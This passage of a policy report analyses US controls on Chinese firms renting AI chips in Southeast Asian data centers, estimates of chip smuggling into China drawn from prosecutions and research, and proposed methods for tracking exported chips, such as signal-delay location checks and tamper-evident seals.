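The last row shows the largest gap in the new control. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, points out that Chinese companies may legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026). American officials could at least inspect those buildings and shut them down, and local power shortages would limit construction.

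Both requirements restrict Southeast Asian operators. Bridge and DayOne, which together hold 35 percent of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators, depend heavily on ByteDance, their main customer. They can't use the American exemption for new chips, and they need a license to keep serving ByteDance. Garcia Herrero writes that American private equity firms own four of the ten operators and are considering selling all four. The control also reaches beyond the region, and Chinese deals in Japan are already under review.

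### The first weeks

Suppliers reacted before BIS had published a decision in any license case. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

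SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The total includes both canceled contracts and delayed ones, which may resume once BIS grants a license. It is also hard to say how much of the loss comes from the control on Chinese tenants and how much from the five-country requirement, which affects even operators with no Chinese customers.

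Much more money is involved than this count suggests. Garcia Herrero reports that 15 Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion of a loan to ByteDance, reportedly for data centers in the region. That is 64 percent of the loan, which therefore totals almost $30 billion.

*Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. The rule may hurt Moonshot more, because the company already has less computing power than it can pay for. As a hypothetical example, losing overseas chips might lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year.

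That would be a setback, but a smaller one than it sounds. A company's newest model is on average three months old if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every year. If each new model were as close to the frontier as before, Moonshot would on average fall another three months behind. It would fall further behind if it also had to train smaller models. But the rule allows licenses and small rentals, so Moonshot may not lose all its overseas computing.

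### Renting compared with shipping

The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the control a "logical extension" of the older control on sales to Chinese-owned companies. Chips are worth restricting because of their computing power, and a developer gets the same model whether it trains in Johor or Shenzhen. Once it has downloaded the weights, it can run the model on chips at home.

The opposing argument is that it matters who holds the chip. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, argues that the Malaysian route was mostly a system the US government chose for good reasons. A chip in Johor can't end up in a Chinese military laboratory unless someone moves it. The Chinese military would also be reckless to run secret work on a foreign company's servers. And Washington can end a rental, as its February deadline shows, but it can't recall an H200 from Shenzhen.

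Cutting off a customer only prevents future use, though. If BIS learns in March that a customer finished training a dangerous model in February, the customer already has the weights. Monitoring customers is harder than cutting them off. An operator can see how many chips a customer uses, how much power they draw and often how much data they exchange, which may be enough to tell a large training run from routine work. But it usually can't see what the model is for, and cloud companies promise their customers confidentiality. An operator that earns most of its revenue from ByteDance also has little reason to look closely.

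BIS itself relies on some monitoring by operators. Its exception for recommender systems makes sense only if operators can tell a recommender from a language model, and operators who can do that could also enforce limits on training. The January 2026 policy on H200 sales requires a Chinese buyer to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026). BIS was therefore willing to trust a cloud company in China with a task that it now doubts a Malaysian one can perform. Licensing rentals under strict reporting conditions would be more consistent.

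SemiAnalysis supports some restrictions but warned in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), days before the rule, that poorly designed ones would damage American interests. The rule could do this by sending customers to Chinese suppliers. Kok and colleagues see Chinese firms turning further toward homegrown chips. In the short run, Chinese suppliers have little to offer. Garcia Herrero puts the performance of Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 at 55 to 75 percent below the H100's, so a customer would need between 2.2 and 4 of them to replace each H100. Huawei must also share SMIC's limited capacity with makers of phone and car chips.

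Customers may instead turn to the H200s that BIS has licensed for China. AIAIAI.FYI relays SemiAnalysis's view that Chinese developers may train at home and run their finished models overseas. If they train on imported H200s, the rule will have moved some of their work from chips that Washington can cut off to chips that it can't. Beijing's import limits currently keep that shift small, but Washington doesn't control them.

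On balance, BIS is right that large rentals defeated much of the purpose of a ban on sales, at least for training, though its critics are right that a rented chip is safer than a sold one. With case-by-case licensing, BIS can act on both points by allowing some rentals and refusing others.

### Whether earlier rentals were lawful

The rule also contains statements about the legal status of older data centers that served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable". They matter because a company that broke export law can face large fines for past transactions, even if it stops now.

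The operators' best evidence is BIS's own advice. In January 2009 the bureau issued an opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that data centers were therefore free to offer remote access to places where the chips needed an export license. The rule's summary also describes its restrictions as "new", and the House passed a bill to close the gap, which suggests that existing law had not already closed it.

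The government has a stronger case for restricting some rental deals than others. BIS warned in May 2025 that suppliers might need a license if they knew that a cloud company would use the chips to train models for weapons or military-intelligence purposes. The 2023 control on buyers with Chinese headquarters also applied if a Chinese company secretly owned the cloud company. The case is less clear when someone buys and equips a data center for a single Chinese tenant whose engineers choose and run the servers, though BIS could argue that the tenant was the real recipient of the chips.

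An ordinary rental on shared servers was probably lawful, while a front company's purchase was not. A dedicated data center may or may not have been lawful, depending on who paid for the hardware and who controlled it. BIS could narrow the dispute by saying in its final rule which arrangements it considers past violations, but if an operator fought a penalty, only a court could settle it.

### What would settle the question

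Moonshot's releases after February 17, 2027 will be the first real test of how much rentals mattered. If they slow while developers with more chips of their own keep their pace, rentals were making up for much of the computing power that the controls blocked. If Moonshot keeps its old pace without overseas chips, it either didn't need them much or replaced them with licensed, Chinese or smuggled ones.

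Garcia Herrero suggests several earlier signs, including GPU rental prices, Malaysia's server imports, canceled leases and license approvals for Chinese tenants. Falling rental prices in Southeast Asia would suggest that Chinese customers had left and no one had replaced them. The approvals matter most, because if BIS licenses nearly all existing rentals, Chinese tenants will keep using the chips, though the U.S. government will know who they are.

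BIS could also test whether operators can monitor their customers. It could license a few large rentals on condition that the operators log every big training run, and then have independent auditors look for runs the operators missed. The bureau may have to decide before the deadline, because the trade truce between the United States and China ends more than five weeks earlier, on January 10, and Beijing has good reason to ask for the rule's repeal in any new deal.

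## How many restricted chips are diverted, and how

Smuggled chips are harder to count than rented ones, which stay in data centers outside China and whose owners know who pays for them. A smuggled chip is usually in China before anyone notices it is missing, so researchers have to estimate the number smuggled from court cases, sellers' advertisements and customs records. Their estimates vary widely.

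### The published estimates

The most detailed estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak 8-bit speed divided by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. An H200 counts as 1, a B200 as about 2.3 and the older A100 as about a third.

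Epoch AI estimates the number of diverted chips from export-side reports and from sales in China. For the first estimate, it adds up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, discounts the total for false allegations, and scales it up for undiscovered cases. This gives about 530,000 chips. For the second, it multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells, which gives about 700,000. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 a year.

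The seller method comes from a 2025 working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable, and several sellers may have advertised the same chips. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later projected their figure into 2025.

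Journalists have reported the dollar value of smuggled chips rather than their number. In 2024 The Information interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million, according to congressional testimony by the policy analyst Gregory Allen. A year later, the Financial Times reported that $1 billion worth of Nvidia AI chips had been smuggled to China in the three months after BIS stopped sales of the H20.

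Customs records provide another check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China.

| Estimate | Period | Original figure | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Zakaria | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
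| Epoch AI, main estimate | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Epoch AI, trade data | 2024 and 2025 | More than $3 billion | About 120,000 to 170,000 |
| The Information | Until mid-2024 | More than $800 million | At least 16,000 |
| Financial Times | April to July 2025 | More than $1 billion | About 44,000 |

Epoch AI converted the figures from CNAS and the Financial Times. The figure for The Information is based on an assumed price of $50,000 per H100, a typical black-market price in the cases Epoch AI lists. The trade figure is based on prices from the same cases, ranging from about $25,000 for an H100 to $18,000 per H100-equivalent for a mix with many B200s.

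### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference between the estimates disappears when they cover the same period. For 2024, Epoch AI estimates 159,000 H100-equivalents, about 1.5 times the CNAS figure. For 2025, it estimates 480,000, about 1.5 times Zakaria's figure. In both years, roughly half of the remaining difference comes from Epoch AI's higher chip count and half from its assumption that smugglers handled more powerful chips.

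The agreement among the three models is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for the Chinese side of its estimate. All three also rely on many of the same news reports. The trade data are more independent, but they cover only one route and the goods that importers declared. Part of the gap may also come from how customs offices record trade rather than from diversion. They often attribute goods to the country where they were made, so a server built in Malaysia and sold through Singapore can appear as an import from Malaysia in China's records and as an export to Singapore in Malaysia's.

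Two cases account for most of the known diversions. Of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table of export-side cases, about 141,000 come from the prosecution over Supermicro servers and 111,000 from Megaspeed. Neither case has gone to trial.

The detection rate affects the estimate even more. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. If investigators and journalists discover a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 600,000. If they discover a tenth, it is 1.5 million, and if they discover four fifths, it is under 190,000. Epoch AI considers detection rates across that range plausible and uses 25 percent as its central value, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. There is little reason to expect chip smugglers to be caught at the same rate as tax evaders, so the central estimate of 660,000 is much less certain than the conclusion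 that smugglers moved at least tens of thousands of chips.

### The routes into China

Most of the routes in court records begin with an ordinary sale. Nvidia sells some chips directly and many more through server makers, which in turn supply distributors and a large number of small resellers, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe. A smuggler has to enter this chain as a plausible customer. Prosecutors describe four methods, often in combination:

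- **False end users:** A company claims that the servers are for its own use in a country where the seller may deliver them.
- **Intermediary companies:** A front company places the order, so the Chinese customer's name does not appear on it.
- **Transshipment:** Freight companies receive the servers in a third country, often Malaysia or Singapore, and send them on to China under new paperwork.
- **Resale:** Brokers in China divide large shipments among many buyers.

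The last step, selling the chips in China, is the easiest because Chinese law doesn't forbid it. Sellers advertised H100s and H200s openly on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

Each resale also makes it harder to hold the original seller responsible. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under US law, Nvidia and the server makers are liable for a later diversion only if they had "knowledge" of it in the broad legal sense. A foreign reseller is liable too, but American prosecutors first have to get the person into custody.

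In November 2026, BIS extended the license requirement to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. This makes the first method harder there, since officials now review many buyers before delivery. It may also push smugglers toward front companies in places the requirement still doesn't cover, such as Japan.

### Prosecutions

Guilty pleas are the firmest evidence of diversion. Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner, Alan Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a case over at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s that they had exported or tried to export. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 of those H100s as having reached China.

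The largest case concerns servers from Supermicro, a Californian manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. They allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers on the men's instructions in 2024 and 2025 and falsely claimed to be the end user (Justice Department, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Prosecutors say that a logistics company then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes for China, and that the defendants set up thousands of non-working replicas to deceive inspectors.

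The indictment alleges that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That would be about 16,000 chips at Epoch AI's average price for the case. The indictment gives no firm figure for any other period, though news reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which says the men's alleged conduct violated its policies. In a separate case later in March, prosecutors charged three other people with trying to ship servers, probably Supermicro's, to China (CRN, *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling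 Case*).

The Earthmade Computer case is newer and so far consists only of allegations. On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns the small California technology company. He faces three counts over servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Prosecutors say that he and others sent the servers through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 with false documents about their users. Two Malaysian shipping companies allegedly paid Earthmade more than $176 million in ten months, according to Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026).

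One Earthmade order was for 27 servers and totaled about $7.6 million, or $280,000 per server. If all the servers cost that much and each held eight GPUs, $300 million would buy about 8,500 GPUs. Epoch AI's April 2026 table does not include the case, although the alleged shipments ended in 2024. The list of known cases for 2024 is therefore still growing, which suggests that investigators had discovered a smaller share of that year's smuggling than the table showed.

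Smaller operations can also run for a long time. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) reports that prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals in August 2025 with shipping Nvidia chips through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia from October 2022 to July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the case involved about 1,600 chips. If the charges are true, the shipments began the month BIS introduced the controls and continued for almost three years.

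### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore with data centers in Malaysia. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion or more, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. Epoch AI counts the difference, 50,000 chips, as missing. These chips were not necessarily smuggled, since Megaspeed could have stored some elsewhere or sold them legally, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

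The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to AP's *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026). On December 8, 2026, prosecutors formally alleged for the first time that Megaspeed was involved in smuggling. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced that they had added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese electronics executive, to the Supermicro case. They accused him of financing servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranging the servers' shipment to China, including to customers with ties to the Chinese military.

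Supermicro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in February 2025. Prosecutors allege that Liaw then asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). If each server held eight GPUs, this order alone would include more than 8,000 GPUs.

Shao is a fugitive. Megaspeed says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is conducting an internal inquiry. Oreskovic (2026) notes in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* that the charges do not accuse Nvidia or Jensen Huang of taking part. Huang told Congress that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, but promised to investigate further.

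The case also affected the timing of the November 2026 rule. BIS released it within days of Huang's temporary resignation over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials suspect the executive of ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the chip measures in the defense bill gained momentum also because of the scandal.

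The scandal probably explains the timing of BIS's action better than its content. The bureau had been studying rented computing since at least August, and sending restricted servers to China without a license was already illegal. But if the new license requirement for Singapore and Malaysia had existed in 2024, BIS would have had to decide whether to let a company under investigation buy tens of thousands of GPUs.

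### Sales to foreign subsidiaries

Some disputed chips never entered China. BIS's decision in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule left some sellers unsure whether they still needed a license to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore.

The doubt became public a year later, when people in Washington started passing around an unsigned memo called "The floodgates have quietly opened" on May 29, 2026. The memo alleged that no restriction now kept Chinese companies from getting the most advanced chips, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Two days later, BIS issued guidance that companies "must continue to obtain an export license" for such sales. Bloomberg then reported that administration officials disagreed about whether their policy had created a loophole, and whether sellers had used it to supply Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked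 companies in Malaysia and Singapore.

BIS can argue that a decision not to enforce one rule could not repeal an older requirement. Sellers can reply that BIS had merged the two, announced no exception when it stopped enforcement, and took a year to clarify its position. BIS seems to have the better reading of the regulations, but the sellers have a good argument against large penalties for that year. BIS can fine a company for an unlicensed export even if the company didn't know it was breaking the law, but a criminal conviction requires a willful violation.

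Nobody has published a count of these sales. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 includes only chips that smugglers physically moved into China, so it leaves out a Blackwell server at a Chinese company's subsidiary in Johor. If BIS is right about the law, the number of chips that Chinese companies obtained illegally could be well above the number smuggled into China.

### Nvidia's view and the missing data

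In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of Nvidia's large Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tons. Nvidia also argued that building a data center from smuggled parts made little technical or economic sense, because the company services only authorized products.

Huang has since changed his position. On December 1, 2026, he told House investigators that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China". *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) points out that his Senate statement two days later said only that he "did not believe" it was doing so. He now accepts that smuggling happens but says it happens further down the supply chain, after Nvidia has sold its chips to server makers. He said of the final users, "They're not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026,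 *Jensen Huang hearing*).

What Nvidia knew about chip diversion remains in dispute. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to the company. The letters could show whether Nvidia ignored warnings, but probably not how many chips were diverted.

The argument that smuggling is impractical is strongest for Nvidia's largest systems, which fill a rack and need liquid cooling, and weak for eight-GPU servers, which fit on a pallet. Smuggled chips lack official support, but Reuters found about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen that repaired banned Nvidia chips in 2025.

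Epoch AI's central estimate of diverted computing power is about 3 percent of the world's AI total, so the diverted chips could be minor for Nvidia's business. But the same estimate is roughly a third of China's AI computing power, and the upper end of the range is more than half.

Prices suggest that smuggling doesn't meet Chinese demand. Around 2024, smuggled H100s cost about twice the manufacturer's price in some of the cases Epoch AI lists. H200 servers have since roughly tripled in price in mainland China. Smugglers may be bringing in fewer chips, or buyers may want more, so the price alone doesn't show how many are arriving.

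Better records could narrow the range considerably. BIS holds license applications and export filings. Avellar and Grunewald note that these show cumulative shipments rather than what a data center has now, and that most companies don't have to keep inventory logs for BIS. American export filings also leave out servers that go straight from Taiwan to Malaysia. Nvidia and the server makers could fill much of this gap with their lists of serial numbers and first buyers.

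With those lists, auditors could draw a random sample of chips sold in Southeast Asia in 2024 and 2025 and check whether the buyers still have them. If 50 chips out of 1,000 were missing without a good explanation, about 5 percent of the region's chips would be unaccounted for. This estimate wouldn't depend on press reports of smuggling. Smuggled chips tend to come from a few buyers, so the auditors would have to sample many companies as well as many chips.

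Serial numbers from smuggled servers in China would help researchers estimate the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which is the largest uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate. If researchers collected serial numbers from 100 smuggled servers at Chinese resellers and repair shops, and 25 matched cases prosecutors already knew about, that would support Epoch AI's assumption that investigators find about a quarter of the trade. If only five matched, even Epoch AI's upper estimate of smuggling might be too low.

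## Whether governments can track chips after export

An audit of past sales could show how many chips are missing, but by then the chips would probably be in China. To cut off a dishonest buyer before its next order arrives, BIS has to learn within weeks that a chip has left its approved site.

### How BIS checks chips now

Most checking happens before a sale, when BIS reviews the license application and the exporter screens the customer. After delivery, BIS relies on license conditions, records and occasional visits. For example, a data center operator with "validated end user" status must keep an inventory log and report twice a year.

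The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is small for the job of tracking exported chips. In the 2025 fiscal year it had a budget of $191 million and roughly 600 employees. About a dozen were export control officers stationed abroad, and one of those officers covered Southeast Asia and Australia. In the 2023 fiscal year, BIS completed about 1,500 end-use checks, which are visits to find out whether a buyer is genuine and still has the goods. Those checks covered everything BIS controls, including aircraft parts and machine tools.

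The Trump administration asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald expect that even this would leave the bureau short of resources. They want exporters and independent auditors to do much of the work, although BIS has no system yet for accrediting such auditors. These are the main methods, some in use and some proposed:

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
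| Export filings and customs data | Shipping papers that contradict one another | Forged papers, and moves after delivery |
| Customer checks | Hidden Chinese owners, or a buyer with no plausible use for the chips | What an accepted buyer does later |
| Sellers' serial number records | Who first bought a chip that turns up in China | Resales |
| Site visits | Whether the chips are there and working that day | Moves before or after the visit |
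| Live video | Much the same, at lower cost | Staged or computer-generated footage |
| Return requests | Whether the owner can produce a particular chip at short notice | Chips that nobody asks for |

Inspectors can be deceived even when they visit in person. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm while inspectors looked at the replica servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone they meet, look for altered labels and test whether the equipment runs. The strongest check is to switch on a chip and verify its identity electronically, because a sticker is easy to copy.

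Under a return request, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A small sample can expose a large diversion. If an owner has sold 5 percent of its chips, a request for 60 chips has a 95 percent chance of including at least one that was sold (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). But BIS would first need a register of serial numbers and owners, which it doesn't have.

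Avellar and Grunewald think the requests would place little burden on owners, since data centers already replace faulty chips. In a fleet of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, technicians replaced about 0.45 percent a year. Chips in newer systems are less convenient to remove, because a technician may have to pull out a liquid-cooled tray of several processors to reach one.

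### Location from signal delay

A cheaper method is to time a message. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Half of that time is for the outward trip, so:

Maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

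If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables take detours and every router adds time. (A signal that traveled through air instead of fiber could go faster, so the strict physical limit is about 1,500 kilometers.)

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip is in Johor, just across the strait. A reply after 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 kilometers of the landmark, which rules out China. A reply over fiber from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

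A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network or the chip's owner may have delayed it. If the reply takes 60 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 kilometers of the landmark, an area that includes both Johor and Shenzhen. Adding landmarks helps locate the chip only if it replies quickly to at least one of them.

The first of these abilities is usually enough for enforcement. If the owner in Johor has to keep proving that the chip is still there, BIS can investigate when the proof stops, even if it doesn't know that the chip is in Shenzhen.

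The proof also has to come from the right chip, since any computer in Johor could reply quickly. The method therefore uses a secret key inside the processor:

1. The manufacturer stores a unique secret key in each chip and keeps a matching public key.
2. The landmark sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
4. The landmark checks the signature with the public key, and compares the delay with the limit for the approved site.

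The number is new each time, so an old reply can't be reused. Someone who had moved the chip to Shenzhen would have to forward the number there and send the signature back, which takes time. Nvidia's recent AI chips already contain such keys, and engineers have built a rudimentary version of the whole system for the H100.

An attacker might still extract a chip's key, take over a landmark server or use a faster connection than the verifier expects. A more ordinary problem is that delay checks work only when the chip is switched on and connected, so they can't track a server while it passes through a warehouse. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the servers left for China from a logistics company. BIS would notice such a diversion only if it knew when the servers were supposed to start reporting.

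Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. At its latest quarterly revenue, Nvidia takes in $12.5 million about every 15 minutes.

### A 5G radio in the chip package

Delays vary even when nobody is cheating, and on the ordinary internet the server's software and every router along the way add to the variation. The verifier must therefore set its limit high enough to accept slow but honest replies. Each millisecond between the fastest honest reply and that limit lets an attacker hide a detour of about 100 kilometers.

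In November 2026 Rajaraman and colleagues, engineers at Texas A&M University, proposed to avoid most of this with a mobile network. They would put a 5G radio in the same package as the GPU and a private base station at each approved data center. A check would work like this:

1. The verifier sends a random challenge through the base station, which a licensed carrier runs.
2. The chip's radio receives the challenge, and a circuit in the package returns a sealed reply that names the base station.
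3. The verifier times the reply and compares the base station's name with the carrier's own records.
4. If everything matches, the verifier grants a short "lease". A chip whose lease runs out stops computing until it passes another check.

In simulations, honest replies varied by 2.60 milliseconds, enough to hide a detour of about 260 kilometers. On an ordinary 5G cell they varied by 39.28 milliseconds. The difference shows in how many replies the verifier rejected when an attacker forwarded the signal over fiber from farther away:

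| Length of the detour | Ordinary 5G | Proposed system |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest chip) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 250 km | 0.1% | 98.8% |
| 500 km | 0.1% | 100% |
| 1,000 km | 0.4% | 100% |
| 2,000 km | 100% | 100% |

Repeated checks can reveal shorter detours. The verifier detected all 20 simulated chips at 100 kilometers by counting failures over 1,000 checks. Checks in Johor don't need such precision, but checks in Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometers from the Chinese border, might.

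The system uses leases because any strict time limit will sometimes reject an honest chip. When the researchers replayed their data, a rule that permanently locked a chip after one failure disabled 11 of 20 honest chips. With leases, no honest chip stopped for more than one round.

All of these results come from a simulated cell with one chip and no other traffic, whereas a large data center has tens of thousands of chips. The researchers also did not simulate the comparison with the carrier's records. The design requires new hardware, so it cannot work for chips already in use and is at best an option for a later generation.

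### Seals and tamper evidence

A chip's owner has it for years and can open it in a laboratory, so demanding a tracking system that nobody can defeat is unrealistic. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues for hardware that is tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) takes this approach to nuclear material. Its inspectors assume that a determined state could break a seal, and rely on detecting the break.

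An inspector would record the chips' serial numbers, test a sample of the chips, seal the server cabinets, and return unannounced to check that the seals are intact. Cameras can monitor the cabinets between visits. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another, so that if someone blocks one, another records them.

Until the early 1990s, the IAEA concentrated its nuclear inspections on sites that governments declared, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. Chip inspectors who visited only declared data centers would repeat the mistake. They would have an advantage, however, because a few companies design nearly all leading AI chips and know every serial number. With a complete register, inspectors would find that a chip in a secret data center was missing from its registered location.

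Location tracking also has a narrower purpose than some related proposals. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those an international treaty would most need, such as meters that count a chip's calculations, are the least developed. Ansari cites one estimate that such on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. A location check can't replace these meters because it would not reveal that a chip in Johor was training a model for someone renting it from Beijing.

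### Nvidia's software and G42's controls

Nvidia introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. It combines status data from the server with communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that the tool is free. It was optional at first, but on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. It also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly have to join a monitoring program to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

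Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. That is the largest known deployment of location checks on AI chips, but the GPUs probably provide only about 1 percent of the world's AI computing power, even if all of them are B200s. In its announcement, Nvidia doesn't say how often the tool has detected a moved chip or raised a false alarm.

*Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the tracking as "hardware-level" in its headline, which makes it sound harder to avoid than it is. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the operator installs the software and can therefore disable or remove it. Nvidia can respond by refusing to provide more chips and support, which would matter a great deal to a growing cloud company but very little to a front company that planned to order once and disappear. A smuggler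 can also claim to be something other than a neocloud.

The Emirati company G42 instead keeps its American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which combines physical security, customer screening and monitoring of who uses the computing power. Its American authorization allows it to buy about a third as many GPUs as Fleet Intelligence covers. The public evidence that the scheme works comes mostly from G42 itself. Chips are easier to track at G42 than at resellers in Malaysia, because G42 is a single company with large, well-known sites and hopes to buy many more chips.

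### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Supermicro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The defense bill awaiting final votes in December would require companies to track their chips, Shepardson and Freifeld report.

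The details come from the version that Huizenga (2026) offered as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* in June. It would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data center chips that companies export, send on to another country or transfer within one. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. If the final law keeps the June deadlines and the president signs it in December 2026, the timetable will be:

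| Time after signing | What the Commerce Department must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to require | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Propose regulations | September 2027 |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require the mechanisms | December 2027 |
| 2 years | Assess possible improvements, then do so again every year for three years | December 2028 |

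The department could require improvements up to two years after an assessment, so the first of them might not take effect until late 2030.

The act lets the department choose periodic inspections, regular statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, or delay checks with landmark servers, so it doesn't necessarily require electronic tracking. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also let the department choose other methods. The June text lets the department set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it could accept a statement from Microsoft and require delay checks from a new company in Johor.

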